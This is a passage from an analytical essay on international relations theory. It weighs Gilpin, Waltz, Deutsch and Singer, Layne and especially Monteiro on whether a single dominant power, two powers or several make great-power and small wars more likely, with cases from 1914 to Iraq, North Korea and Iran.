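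British leadership also failed to prevent smaller wars between great powers. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 while Britain stood aside, and the resulting unification of Germany ended the equilibrium of 1815. Because Britain could not stop this, it was not dominant in Europe, where the great powers were most likely to fight.

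The end of the British period gives Gilpin's theory more support. Industry spread from Britain to the continent, Germany grew, and the two countries raced to build battleships before the First World War. But Gilpin lists two other rivalries that drew Europe into the war: France against Germany over Alsace-Lorraine, and Germany and Austria against Russia in the Balkans. Neither was a contest between the leader and its challenger. British decline may have made the war larger without being the main reason it started.

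### The interwar years and the handover to the United States

The years between the world wars are the clearest case of an order without a leader, and they went very badly. Kindleberger complained that the United States would not act, so the period does not show that the world lacked a state strong enough to lead. The case supports Wohlforth's later concession that peace depends partly on what the strongest state chooses to do.

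Kindleberger's theory also explains a depression, and it needs further steps to explain a world war. Economic collapse helped extremist parties, but Gilpin explains the Second World War more directly. He thinks the Versailles settlement of 1919 failed because, unlike earlier great settlements, it did not reflect the real balance of power. More generous American lending might have softened the depression without fixing that problem.

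The rise of the United States past Britain is the hardest case for a simple theory of parity to explain. The American economy caught up with the British one by the early 1870s and then pulled far ahead, yet the two countries did not fight. Britain made concessions instead. In 1895, for example, the United States demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed.

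Power transition theorists can answer that the United States was broadly satisfied with an order built on trade and on principles that many Americans shared. This is plausible, but it explains nothing if the only evidence that a challenger was satisfied is that it did not go to war. Kim tries to avoid this circular reasoning by inferring satisfaction from how closely a state's alliances match the leader's. This method is of little help here because the United States had no European allies in the late nineteenth century. Britain was also worried about a rising power much closer to home, and an ocean made American growth less frightening.

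For Gilpin, the peaceful handover from Britain to the United States is less of an exception than it looks. He notes that the main beneficiary of a hegemonic war is often a rising state on the edge of the system, as Macedonia was after Athens and Sparta had exhausted each other. The United States took over leadership from Britain without the two countries fighting each other, but only after two world wars against Germany. The case shows that a declining leader and a rising state can come to terms, but not that the world can expect a change of leader without a major war.

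### Institutions that restrain the leader

If satisfaction matters as much as parity, a leader might avoid the end of Gilpin's cycle by making its order attractive to others. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, argues that the United States did this. Some leaders hold their order together by coercion, and weaker states would overturn it if they could. Others provide enough useful services, such as protection or access to a large market, that weaker states tolerate their leadership. In the most developed kind of order, institutions place real limits on the leader's power and give other states regular ways to influence it.

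Fearon's framework leaves open the problem that nobody can hold the strongest state to its promises. Weaker states fear that a leader will dominate or abandon them. Alliances with joint procedures, shared economic rules and an open democratic government do not remove these dangers, but Ikenberry argues that they make American commitments more believable. Other states then have less reason to arm against the United States, even where they could.

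His main evidence is what happened after the Cold War. Waltz expected America's partners to drift away once the Soviet threat was gone. The American economy grew 26 percent between 1990 and 1998, compared with 17 percent in Europe and 7 percent in Japan, so the imbalance that was supposed to frighten them grew. Yet the members of NATO and of the alliance between the United States and Japan reaffirmed and deepened their ties, and Germany and Japan continued to host American troops.

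This is hard for Waltz to explain, but it fits Wohlforth's explanation as well as Ikenberry's. The Iraq war of 2003 is a somewhat better test of the two. The United States invaded without the approval of the UN Security Council and over the objections of France and Germany, which suggests that institutions restrained it less than Ikenberry's account implies. Even so, its allies did not arm or form a coalition against it. Either the remaining institutions still reassured them, or the allies' restraint never depended on institutions as much as Ikenberry thought.

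Monteiro objects that Ikenberry has explained American leadership rather than unipolarity. Ikenberry's own chronology supports this objection. The United States made the central bargains after the Second World War, when the Soviet Union was becoming the second pole, and for four decades those bargains ordered only part of the world. The number of poles later changed, but the institutions stayed much the same. An autocratic unipole might never build such institutions, and an American government that cared less about them could discard them while the United States remained the only pole.

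## The view that several balanced powers restrain one another

If a dominant state can discard the institutions that restrain it, other states may have to rely on their own power. Balance-of-power theorists offer two different arguments for preferring a world with several strong states. One is that each great power has too many relationships to manage for a single rivalry to dominate its foreign policy. The other is that a strong state behaves well only when other states can stop it.

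### Divided attention and crossed loyalties

The political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer used arithmetic to make the first argument in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). Among N powers there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so three powers form 3 pairs and five form 10. A power that divides its attention evenly among the N − 1 others gives each a share of 1/(N − 1), which is a half when there are three powers and a quarter when there are five.

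Deutsch and Singer suggested that a state must give another some minimum share of its attention before their quarrel can move toward armed conflict. If the minimum is 30 percent, any two of four powers could reach it, since each can give a third of its attention to each of the others. With five powers, an equal split gives each of the others only a quarter, so two powers could reach the minimum only by neglecting the rest. Divided attention should also slow arms races, because a power with four others to watch will react less strongly to what any one of them builds.

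Adding powers to a system can lower the risk of war between any two of them, because each power divides its attention among more rivals, but it also increases the number of pairs that could fight. If the risk for each pair falls in proportion to the attention the two powers give each other, adding powers makes the whole system more dangerous. If the risk falls with the square of that attention, the system becomes slightly safer.

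| Powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Total risk, proportional to attention | Total risk, proportional to attention squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 0.63 |

An attention threshold of the kind Deutsch and Singer proposed would strengthen the case for having more powers, but the arithmetic cannot show that such a threshold exists. Powers also don't have to divide their attention evenly. A state with one frightening neighbor will watch that neighbor most closely, no matter how many other powers there are.

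Their other reason for preferring several powers was that the powers would have more cross-cutting ties. With only two sides, every dispute sets the same states against each other, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. Among several independent powers, a state's opponent on one issue may be its partner on the next, which gives it a reason to keep disputes within limits. Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), adds that some states will then be in a position to mediate between the two sides of a quarrel. They can propose terms that neither side would accept from its enemy, or offer a neutral place to meet, as France did for the United States and North Vietnam in 1968.

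Such ties can also make conflicts worse. A state that feels threatened in one dispute may inflame another to split the coalition against it. Wayman gives the example of the Soviet Union, which faced an Arab world that disliked communism and won favor with militant Arabs by arming them against Israel.

A more serious difficulty is that several powers may still form two hostile blocs. Wayman therefore separates the distribution of power from the pattern of alignments. He argues that two tight blocs make war more likely, while concentrating power in two states keeps wars smaller. Twentieth-century data fit both claims. The cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer describe depend on the absence of blocs, which a larger number of powers allows but does not guarantee.

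Deutsch and Singer thought that even a multipolar balance would destroy itself in the long run, though more slowly than a world of two tight blocs. They hoped that a spread of power in the 1960s would allow time to find a more dependable basis for order. They also defined a stable system as one in which, among other things, no single nation becomes dominant. By that definition a unipolar system is unstable however little war it has, so their conclusion about stability can't show whether one power is more dangerous than several. Their count of pairs can't show this either, because one power forms no pairs.

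### The case for two powers

Waltz argued in 1964 that two powers are safer than many, and restated the case in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). He thought close attention stopped trouble early. With two great powers, neither can doubt where the main danger lies or hope somebody else will deal with it. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman could not dismiss Korea as a faraway country about which Americans knew nothing, as Neville Chamberlain had dismissed Czechoslovakia in 1938. With several powers, it is less clear who threatens whom and who should respond, and an aggressor can hope its opponents will fail to unite.

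Two powers therefore typically err by overreacting, and several powers by miscalculating. Waltz considers overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. This ranking is reasonable if the main aim is to avoid another world war. It is harder to accept if every death in war counts equally, since the limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people.

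Two very strong powers also depend less on their allies. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956, they hoped to present the United States with an accomplished fact. The United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because Britain and France needed American protection far more than it needed theirs.

Waltz's argument for a two-power system does not support unipolarity. In his account, the two powers respond promptly and act with some care because each faces the other, and a lone power has no equal.

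Mearsheimer also thinks that two powers are safest, but he divides multipolar systems into balanced and unbalanced ones. He considers unbalanced systems the most dangerous, because one of several great powers is strong enough to try to dominate its region. Having several powers then offers little protection, since their ability to restrain one another depends on rough equality. He disagrees with Monteiro about how many great powers there now are, and in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014) he counts China and Russia alongside the United States.

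### July 1914 and the 1930s

Both world wars began in systems with several great powers, and the powers failed to keep the peace in opposite ways.

According to Waltz, the members of each alliance in 1914 were so close in strength that they could not do without one another. The collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe, so if Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow. For the same reason, Russia could not let Germany defeat France. Any member could drag its partners into a war, and they could not hold it back.

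After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support. Austria-Hungary made unreasonable demands on Serbia, rejected a conciliatory answer and prepared to invade. Russia mobilized. Germany then followed the Schlieffen Plan, which required it to defeat France before turning on Russia, so a quarrel in the Balkans led to an invasion of western Europe.

In the 1930s Germany's rivals each relied on the others to restrain it. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. In March 1939 Stalin warned that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit. This allowed Hitler to take over countries one at a time. When he took Czechoslovakia, his opponents lost a potential ally with thirty-four divisions, and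 Germany gained the Skoda industrial works.

Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, argue that the same kind of system produced different behavior before each world war because leaders held opposite beliefs about whether attack or defense had the advantage. Before 1914, French and Russian planners came to expect that the first battles in the west would decide the war. Russia could not wait to see who won, so it invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilizing, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Leaders who remembered the trenches of that war expected the next one to be slow. Stalin thought France and Britain could hold out for a long time without him, and was astonished when France collapsed in 1940.

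Both beliefs were almost exactly wrong. Defense was strong in 1914, and conditions favored the attacker much more by the late 1930s. Christensen and Snyder attribute the errors partly to the lessons of the last big war and partly to generals, who prefer to attack and had more freedom from civilian control before 1914. Britain in 1914 also fits their explanation. The Channel protected it, so it could limit its first commitment to about four divisions.

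This explanation makes Waltz's theory more precise, but it also makes the number of powers less important. A multipolar system can fail because allies are too loyal to one another or not loyal enough, depending on what leaders believe about war.

By 1914 the European powers had formed two blocs and lost many of the cross-cutting ties that Deutsch and Singer expected to moderate conflict. France and Russia had formed their bloc to balance against Germany, which is how several powers are supposed to restrain a strong one. This weakens the defense that Deutsch and Singer's theory did not apply to a Europe split into two blocs.

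The 1930s are a harder case for this view. The powers had looser ties and several possible enemies to watch, and they were indeed slow to react to Hitler. Slower escalation helps when each side fears the other and neither wants a war, but when one side wants conquest, it gives the aggressor time.

### Whether three powers are a special case

In Deutsch and Singer's calculations, a three-power system differs from a four-power system only in having fewer powers. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that a system of exactly three great powers works differently and is more prone to large great-power wars than a system of two, or of four or more.

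Harrison Wagner made the opposing argument in 1986, that three roughly equal powers should be peaceful. If A attacked B and took its resources, C could not make up the resulting imbalance. C must therefore help B at once, and because A can foresee this, it has little reason to attack.

Motin thinks the greater danger is that two of the three powers will combine. The third cannot match them alone and has no other potential ally, so any cooperation between them threatens its existence. In a larger system, an isolated state has other possible partners, and uncertainty about who will join whom may make an attacker cautious. Waltz saw the same uncertainty as a cause of miscalculation.

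Motin illustrates the choice of partner with three powers that have 9, 6 and 3 points of strength. If the two strongest defeat the weakest and divide its points, they end up with 11 and 7. If the strongest and the weakest defeat the middle power, they end up with 13 and 5. If the two weaker powers defeat the strongest, they end up with 12 and 6.

The middle power does much better by opposing the strongest. The weakest gains only one point more by opposing the strongest than by joining it, and either way it ends up alone with a state at least twice its size. As Motin recognizes, its best hope is that all three survive. In this example, the weakest power therefore has reason to oppose the strongest, but also to stop before the strongest is destroyed.

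Motin finds no clear case of three great powers in modern times, so he studies the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and China in the third and sixth centuries AD. He concludes that these systems were violent and that the two weaker powers tended to ally against the strongest. It is unclear how far these findings apply today, because his argument depends on states fearing destruction. Motin counts the United States, China and Russia as today's three great powers, but he requires a modern great power to have nuclear forces that can survive an attack, and two such states could not easily destroy the third.

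### Why an unopposed state alarms others

Waltz doubted multipolarity, but he did not favor a single dominant state either. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) gives two reasons why unipolarity should be the least durable distribution of power. One is that dominant states weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. The other is that even if the dominant state shows restraint now, weaker states will worry about what it may do later.

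This second reason is a commitment problem. A moderate government in Washington cannot bind its successors, so other states have to plan for those successors too. Good intentions do not remove the worry, because even American leaders who sincerely believe they act for peace and justice decide for themselves what those words mean, and other governments may disagree.

Waltz also thinks that a state without a serious rival becomes less predictable. The Soviet threat gave the United States a steady reason to protect its allies. After that threat disappeared, domestic politics had more influence on American foreign policy. For example, the United States failed to act against the genocidal war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. In Fearon's terms, such inconsistency makes it harder for other states to judge American resolve, so they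 are more likely to miscalculate.

Waltz considered the expansion of NATO an example of something an overwhelmingly strong state has the power to do but should not. He thought it would alienate Russia and push it toward China. He contrasted it with Bismarck's restraint after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866. Prussia took no Austrian territory, and in 1879 Austria-Hungary became Germany's ally. Germany made a lasting enemy of France in 1871 by taking Alsace and most of Lorraine.

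These are good reasons for other states to want a counterweight, but they do not show that a counterweight would make war less likely. Waltz himself expected tension and conflict as China and Japan became great powers. He thought nuclear weapons, rather than the number of powers, would keep the peace between them.

### The counterweight that did not appear

In 1993 Christopher Layne argued that new great powers would soon rise because the United States had no equal. His historical examples were France under Louis XIV, whose strength spurred England and Austria to become great powers, and Britain in the late nineteenth century, when Germany, the United States and Japan rose. These examples give his argument limited support because neither France nor Britain was a unipole. Industrial growth also explains much of the rise of Germany, the United States and Japan, even if fear of Britain played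 no part.

In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne concedes that he and Waltz were wrong to expect a quick return to multipolarity. He gives three reasons. They had underestimated how much second-tier powers would want to align with the United States, even as those powers also wanted to balance against it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that limited what they could do. And, as Brooks and Wohlforth had argued, a state that already dominates is harder to balance against than a rising one.

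Layne still thinks that other states have strong reasons to offset so much power, even if they do not expect an American attack. He points to what he calls leash-slipping, in which states build up their military capabilities to conduct a more independent foreign policy. He objects that writers who see no balancing confuse whether states are trying to offset American power with whether they have yet succeeded. The distinction is sound, but it risks making the theory too easy to confirm, because states may build up their forces for many reasons and Layne could count every such effort as balancing.

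Waltz had a simpler explanation for the delay. Enough great powers survived earlier great wars to form a new balance, but only one remained after the Soviet collapse. He insisted that his theory could predict that a balance would return but not when, so, as with Gilpin's cycle, no length of delay could prove it wrong.

Waltz's more specific forecasts had mixed results. He expected China to become a great power almost without trying, and its economy has since grown enormously. He also expected Japan to become one, probably with nuclear weapons, but it has not built any. It is unclear how much even China's rise supports him. Layne thinks China chose to close the economic and technological gap before starting an arms buildup aimed at the United States, but a country that simply wanted to be rich would have behaved in much the same way at first.

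The record since 1991 therefore counts against the claim that great inequality of power quickly produces a hostile coalition. It is weaker evidence about whether every dominant state would meet so little resistance. Ikenberry (2002), in *America Unrivaled*, raises the possibility that other states held back because of American geography, democracy or protection. If so, an autocratic unipole with land borders in Europe or Asia might meet resistance much sooner.

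If no state balanced against the United States after 1991, that would not count against Deutsch and Singer, who compared systems of several powers with systems of two. It also would not rule out Waltz's worry that an unopposed state will misuse its strength. The United States would have lacked the external restraint he considered necessary, and the way to test his worry is to look at the wars it chose to fight in those years.

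## The view that a dominant state fights frequent wars against weaker ones

When a strong state grows even stronger, weaker states should give way more often. In Fearon's $100 example, a lopsided contest means harsher terms for the weaker side, but both sides are still better off without a war. According to a paper on unipolarity quoted in The American Prospect, as long as everyone knows about the change in power, the states that have lost ground should concede proportionately more, and war should be no more likely than before.

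After the Cold War the United States fought Iraq twice, Serbia once, and the Taliban government of Afghanistan. None of these governments could expect to beat American forces in open battle. Anyone who blames unipolarity for the wars has to explain why the weaker governments did not make a deal first. Monteiro makes the most developed attempt in his 2011/12 article and his 2014 book.

### A weak state without a protector

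With two or more great powers, a weak state that quarrels with one can seek help from another, which tends to turn the quarrel into a confrontation between great powers. Monteiro argues that this cannot happen under unipolarity, so small disputes no longer grow into great-power crises, but a weak state that the unipole threatens has to face it alone.

He calls this position extreme self-help. Minor powers are weak in any system, but a unipolar system is the only kind with no other great power to protect them from the strongest state. Major powers such as Russia and China are poor substitutes because they cannot fight for long far from home. They also have little reason to take risks for a weaker state, since their nuclear weapons already keep them safe and they gain a lot from getting along with the unipole.

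Most minor powers accommodate the unipole. The most likely exceptions are the neighbors of its regional allies. A unipole that wants to keep order in a region needs partners there, and those partners usually have old enemies, who then face the strongest state in the world as well. Such a government may dislike the status quo enough to fight despite a low chance of winning. Monteiro compares these governments with Japan in 1941 and with Egypt and Syria in 1973, which attacked stronger opponents because they found the existing peace unacceptable.

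A recalcitrant minor power will therefore try to arm. It can strengthen its conventional defenses and prepare to fight a stronger army by unconventional means, but nuclear weapons would protect it far better. The unipole has good reasons to oppose its getting them. Once the state had nuclear weapons, the unipole could probably never again threaten to overthrow its government. The state's neighbors might want nuclear weapons too, and a hostile state that was safe from attack might become the start of a larger effort to balance against the unipole.

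Both sides could gain from a deal in which the weak state gives up nuclear weapons and the unipole leaves it in peace. But neither can make a credible promise, because the weak state could still build the weapons later and the unipole could still attack a state that has stayed weak. Libya gave up its nuclear program soon after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, under what Monteiro describes as an implicit threat of military action. In 2011 NATO aircraft, including American ones, helped rebels overthrow the same government.

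### When preventive war pays

A protector can change a stronger state's decision to attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a weak state's acquisition of nuclear weapons would do the unipole 20 units of harm, and that a war to prevent it would do 10. The unipole fights. Now suppose that the weak state has a great-power sponsor, so attacking also carries a 5 percent chance of a larger war that would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from attacking rises to 60 (10 plus 5 percent of 1,000), so the stronger state does better to let the weak one arm. Any chance of the larger war above 1 percent would deter an attack.

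Monteiro points out that a weak state protected by another great power gains less from having its own nuclear weapons, so its promise not to build them is easier to believe. Unipolarity makes both this promise and the unipole's promise not to attack harder to believe, because the weak state has more to gain from arming and the unipole has less to lose from attacking.

This still does not explain why war breaks out. A weak state that knows the unipole will attack if it seeks nuclear weapons should not seek them, and then the unipole has no reason to start a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails if everyone can see whether a state is arming. But a state that can arm in secret may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its enemies know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

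With the same invented numbers, and assuming that a war would reliably end any secret program, the unipole should attack once it thinks the chance of such a program is above 50 percent. If it comes to fear a nuclear-armed enemy more, and raises its estimate of the harm from 20 to 50, a 20 percent chance is enough. It may therefore attack a state that has no program. That state could reduce the suspicion by admitting inspectors, but inspections may also show a possible attacker how weak the state is.

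A weak state can recognize how strong the unipole is and still end up at war with it. It may be unable to prove that it has made the concession the unipole wants, or unwilling to make a concession that would leave it defenseless.

Monteiro describes another route to war that need not involve nuclear weapons. Like Waltz, he thinks a state without a rival is hard to predict. A weak state may try a small conquest or a change of alignment and discover too late that the unipole will fight to reverse it. This is closer to Fearon's problem of private information, although the unipole may not know what it will tolerate until the crisis comes.

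### What the unipole tries to do

The kind of war that follows depends on the unipole's strategy. Monteiro defines three strategies by how the unipole treats the status quo, which consists of borders, states' international alignments and the distribution of power.

| Strategy | What the unipole does | Wars that Monteiro expects |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Tries to preserve all three parts of the status quo | Unipole against recalcitrant minor powers that arm or make small changes |
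| Offensive dominance | Tries to change at least one part in its favor | Unipole against recalcitrant minor powers that reject its demands or arm against it |
| Disengagement | Lets others change the status quo outside its own region | Other states against one another, including major powers |

A unipole can follow different strategies in different regions. According to Monteiro, the United States followed defensive dominance almost everywhere from 1990 to 2001, but largely disengaged from Africa after it left Somalia in 1994. It then turned to offensive dominance in the Middle East from late 2001 to 2005.

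He expects a new unipole to start with some form of dominance, because it inherits alliances from the previous system and sees a chance to remake the world to its liking. It may later disengage if its wars exhaust it or voters turn against them.

Under either form of dominance, one war can make others more likely. When the unipole attacks a recalcitrant state, other recalcitrant states learn that they need better weapons, and they may have time to get them while the unipole is fighting. The war also leaves the unipole with fewer forces to restrain conflicts elsewhere.

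Only complete disengagement would spare the unipole these wars. The United States would have to end its alliances, withdraw its guarantees and bring its forces home from every region outside its own. If it stayed in even one region, weak states elsewhere would worry that it might return, and would arm as if it had never left. Regions without the unipole would have the usual problems of systems with one, two or several strong states. A unipole in the middle of a continent could not withdraw from its neighbors, so Monteiro expects it to fight a larger share of the wars.

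Monteiro's evidence on disengagement is thin, mostly other analysts' forecasts. Africa offers a partial test that he does not pursue. In 1998 Rwanda and Uganda went to war in Congo against a government that Zimbabwe, Angola and Namibia supported. He expects this kind of war when the unipole stays away, but Africa also had many wars during the Cold War, when both superpowers were active there.

Monteiro nonetheless thinks the United States should keep its lead. In the 2014 book he recommends combining defensive dominance with an economic policy that lets rising powers grow. Nuclear weapons protect these powers from conquest, so if the United States neither blocks their growth nor extends its military control in their regions, they have little reason to build forces to match its own. He accepts that this strategy brings frequent wars against weak states, but considers the losses to the United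 States small compared with what it gains from its position. This comparison leaves out the harm to people who live where the United States fights these wars.

### The Gulf War, Kosovo and Kargil

Monteiro offers his cases as illustrations rather than tests, and they fit his theory unevenly.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, convinced that the United States would not oppose it. American leaders had not yet decided what they would tolerate, and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher reportedly persuaded President George H. W. Bush to act. An American-led coalition attacked in January 1991 and expelled the Iraqi army in six weeks. Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army, but Monteiro puts American combat deaths at 148. Afterward, Iraqi Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz complained that Iraq no longer had a patron and said none of this would have happened if Iraq still had the Soviets.

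Aziz's complaint is good evidence that an Iraqi leader felt the loss of a protector, but it is unclear what a protector would have done. Moscow might have deterred the United States from attacking Iraq, or it might have kept Iraq from invading Kuwait. The war also began because Iraq, a weak state, conquered Kuwait, which was weaker still, so it fits Monteiro's argument about miscalculation much better than his argument about weak states that arm out of fear.

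In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Serbian violence in the province of Kosovo. Serbia had rejected the Rambouillet accords, which would have restored Kosovo's autonomy and brought in NATO peacekeepers. During the war Serbia tried to buy time for Russia to put pressure on NATO. Russia instead agreed on a peace plan with the Group of Seven nations in early May and soon pressed Serbia to accept it. Serbia gave in the following month.

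The Kosovo war supports Monteiro's claim that a major power is a poor protector against the unipole. It does not support his argument about arms, since Serbia was not trying to acquire a nuclear deterrent and the violence took place inside its own borders. Monteiro's article classifies the war as a case of defensive dominance, but his book classifies it as offensive dominance, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro in the 2015 roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues. If one war can illustrate either strategy, the labels may be too loose to show which strategy leads to which wars.

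The Kargil War is the weakest of the cases. In May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, India found Pakistani forces on its side of the Line of Control in Kashmir. Monteiro sees the war as an example of major powers fighting while the unipole was busy. But he concedes that Pakistan had begun planning such an operation years earlier and that the timing may have been a coincidence. India and Pakistan had also fought three wars during the Cold War, so they could go to war without a distracted unipole. President Bill Clinton demanded on July 4 that Pakistan withdraw, and it withdrew later that month. That outcome fits Wohlforth's claim that an engaged unipole can limit wars among other states at least as well as it fits Monteiro's theory.

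### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq is Monteiro's strongest example. The United States wanted a friendly government in Baghdad and an end to the weapons programs it believed Iraq had. Iraq had run a secret nuclear program, which came to light during the 1991 war, and gave it up only because UN sanctions kept it from getting what it needed, so it had trouble convincing anyone that it had stopped. The United States attacked on suspicion, which is consistent with Debs and Monteiro's argument, and found no such weapons.

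Monteiro reports that Saddam Hussein seems to have expected France or Russia to protect Iraq by preventing the war. If they failed, he expected his army to inflict enough losses to turn the American public against it. China, France and Russia opposed UN approval for the invasion but did little else to stop it, and the regime fell in three weeks.

Secrecy does not fully explain the decision to invade Iraq. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program when the invasion began. The available information was improving, so a government that cared mainly about resolving its doubts had a reason to wait.

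Taliaferro asks why the United States attacked Iraq, whose power and weapons programs had declined since 1991, instead of Iran, which was growing stronger and had an active nuclear program. Monteiro replies that the attacks of September 11, 2001, made the United States less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Iraqi weapons. In the numerical example, this is like raising the loss from facing a nuclear-armed enemy from 20 to 50. This helps explain why the United States became more willing to attack another country, but American fears about Iran should have risen too.

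### North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran kept working toward a nuclear capability after the Cold War despite American opposition. According to Monteiro, North Korea avoided openly moving to acquire nuclear weapons in the 1990s because doing so might provoke an American attack. It moved faster once the United States adopted a more aggressive strategy in late 2001. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told their American counterparts that their country had nuclear weapons.

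This sequence supports the claim that attacking one recalcitrant state encourages others to arm. But the United States did not attack North Korea, which had no great-power sponsor either. Monteiro attributes this to the damage North Korea could do to South Korea, an American ally. In the numerical example, a weak state can raise the cost of war from 10 to above 20 by threatening a neighbor, even if nobody comes to its aid.

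North Korea also borders China, which sent its army to fight the United States there in 1950. Monteiro ranks China as only a major power, but a war near China could still grow much larger. His claim that no state can protect a minor power from the unipole is therefore much more convincing for Iraq and Serbia than for a state bordering a strong rival of the United States.

Iran's nuclear program dates from the 1950s. Monteiro gives three reasons for its revival after the Cold War: Iran's new supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was more favorable to nuclear weapons than Ruhollah Khomeini had been, the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret program, and American forces stayed in the region. He considers the American presence the most important. Iraq had fought Iran for most of the 1980s, so the discovery of its program would have given Iran a reason to want nuclear weapons in any international system.

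In 2011 Monteiro expected the United States to oppose Iran's nuclear program, by force if necessary. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit the program and accept inspections. Monteiro notes that it did so under an explicit threat of attack. This fits Debs and Monteiro's finding that the threat of preventive war can keep the peace when others can see what a state is building. Such a deal lasts only as long as both sides are willing to keep it, and the United States went to war with Iran in 2026.

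The Libyan and Iranian agreements bear on an objection in Terhalle's *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?* (2011) that Monteiro treats wars against small states as so likely that he leaves no room for diplomacy. This overstates Monteiro's position, since he says that the structure of the system encourages some paths to war but does not determine which states will fight. The objection is still a fair warning against assuming that every confrontation over nuclear weapons is leading to war. Terhalle also objects that Monteiro neglects how economic ties affect smaller states. Monteiro's 2014 book gives economic strategy a large role, but mainly in relations with major powers, so it covers less about the gains from trade or aid that might persuade a small state to cooperate.

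### Whether the missing sponsor makes the difference

The confrontations with Iraq, North Korea and Iran could have happened under any distribution of power. In the 2015 roundtable, Beckley argues that weak states want nuclear weapons mainly because of local enemies. He says that every country that has sought them, including all the recalcitrant states Monteiro discusses, began under bipolarity, and that no state has started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991. Syria may be an exception, because in 2007 Israel bombed a building there that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor.

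Monteiro replies that most if not all of the recalcitrant minor powers (he lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) already had active nuclear weapons programs when the Cold War ended. This explains why so few new programs appeared, but it also means unipolarity did not create the original demand for nuclear weapons. At most, it gave these states more reason to continue and the United States more freedom to stop them.

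Cold War alliances were also less reassuring than Monteiro's contrast requires. Beckley notes that only some minor powers received guarantees, and that most of those still developed or considered nuclear weapons because they feared that their protector would abandon them. Wohlforth adds that reliable guarantees are rare in any system. Even a reliable alliance may not save lives on balance, because allies can spread or prolong a war. Many scholars think that superpower rivalry made regional wars during the Cold War much deadlier.

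Beckley's other objection, which is more serious for the theory, is that a unipole has less reason to fight weak states because it has no rival. A great power with a rival has reason to care about every weak state, since the rival may gain from any defeat. A unipole has less at stake when a weak state defies it. Beckley thinks Monteiro considers how much easier it is for a unipole to attack but ignores this difference in stakes.

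In the numerical example, the great power's expected loss from war is 60 when the weak state has a sponsor. If rivalry also raises the loss from letting the weak state have its way from 20 to 80, the great power fights despite the sponsor. Without a rival, the expected loss from war is only 10, but the unipole does not fight if the loss from letting the weak state have its way has fallen to 8. Unipolarity makes war more likely only if it reduces the expected loss from war by enough to outweigh the lower stakes.

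The Cold War record gives some support to both sides. The United States fought North Korea and North Vietnam even though each had powerful backers, because American leaders thought a defeat would help their main rivals. Yet a backer could limit a war it had not prevented. Fear that China would intervene helped keep American ground troops out of North Vietnam.

In his response to Beckley, Monteiro repeats that when weak states lack a sponsor, they have more reason to want weapons and strong states find war easier. He does not show that these effects outweigh the lower stakes. His theory is more convincing where the unipole cares about a weak state for reasons that have little to do with great-power rivalry, such as nuclear proliferation or the safety of a regional ally.

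### Ideology, temptation and reputation

Extreme self-help cannot explain why so few states resist. Taliaferro points out that, on Monteiro's definition, every minor power lacks the means to deter the United States, yet nearly all of them accommodate it. He thinks ideology and domestic politics are necessary to explain the exceptions and why the United States changes its strategy. Monteiro largely agrees, noting that regimes with ideologies opposed to the unipole's are more likely to resist it, but he leaves ideology out to make the theory simpler and easier to disprove.

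This choice is reasonable for a theory of what unipolarity makes possible, but it limits what the theory can explain. If most weak states never fight the unipole, an important part of explaining any particular war is why it involved that state and not another. Terhalle similarly criticizes Monteiro for neglecting domestic politics in the states that a unipole might want to remake.

The paper that The American Prospect quoted gives domestic politics a larger role on the American side. When one state has a large military advantage, the immediate costs of a war look manageable. The serious costs come later and are open to dispute, so leaders with ideological or political reasons to fight can more easily play them down. Projected costs of occupying Iraq alone exceeded a trillion dollars. If opponents see that the strong state is overreaching, they may resist harder, and the two sides' expectations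 move further apart.

This account solves the opening puzzle without a commitment problem. It requires only that the two sides disagree about what the unipole can achieve with the losses and expense it will accept, not that anyone is secretly building weapons. It also fits Saddam's reported hope that casualties would turn American opinion against the war. Monteiro says that the United States later scaled down its operations in Iraq and Afghanistan partly because they had cost more than it expected.

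Layne agrees that unipolarity is not peaceful but thinks Monteiro has missed other causes. A state without an equal is easily tempted into military adventures because it sees little to stop it. It may also fight to maintain its prestige or convince allies that it will keep its promises. Layne thinks American strategists have tried to reassure allies such as Germany and Japan by fighting in places of little value. In 2005 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that Afghanistan and Iraq had given potential troublemakers a vivid example of what the United States could do.

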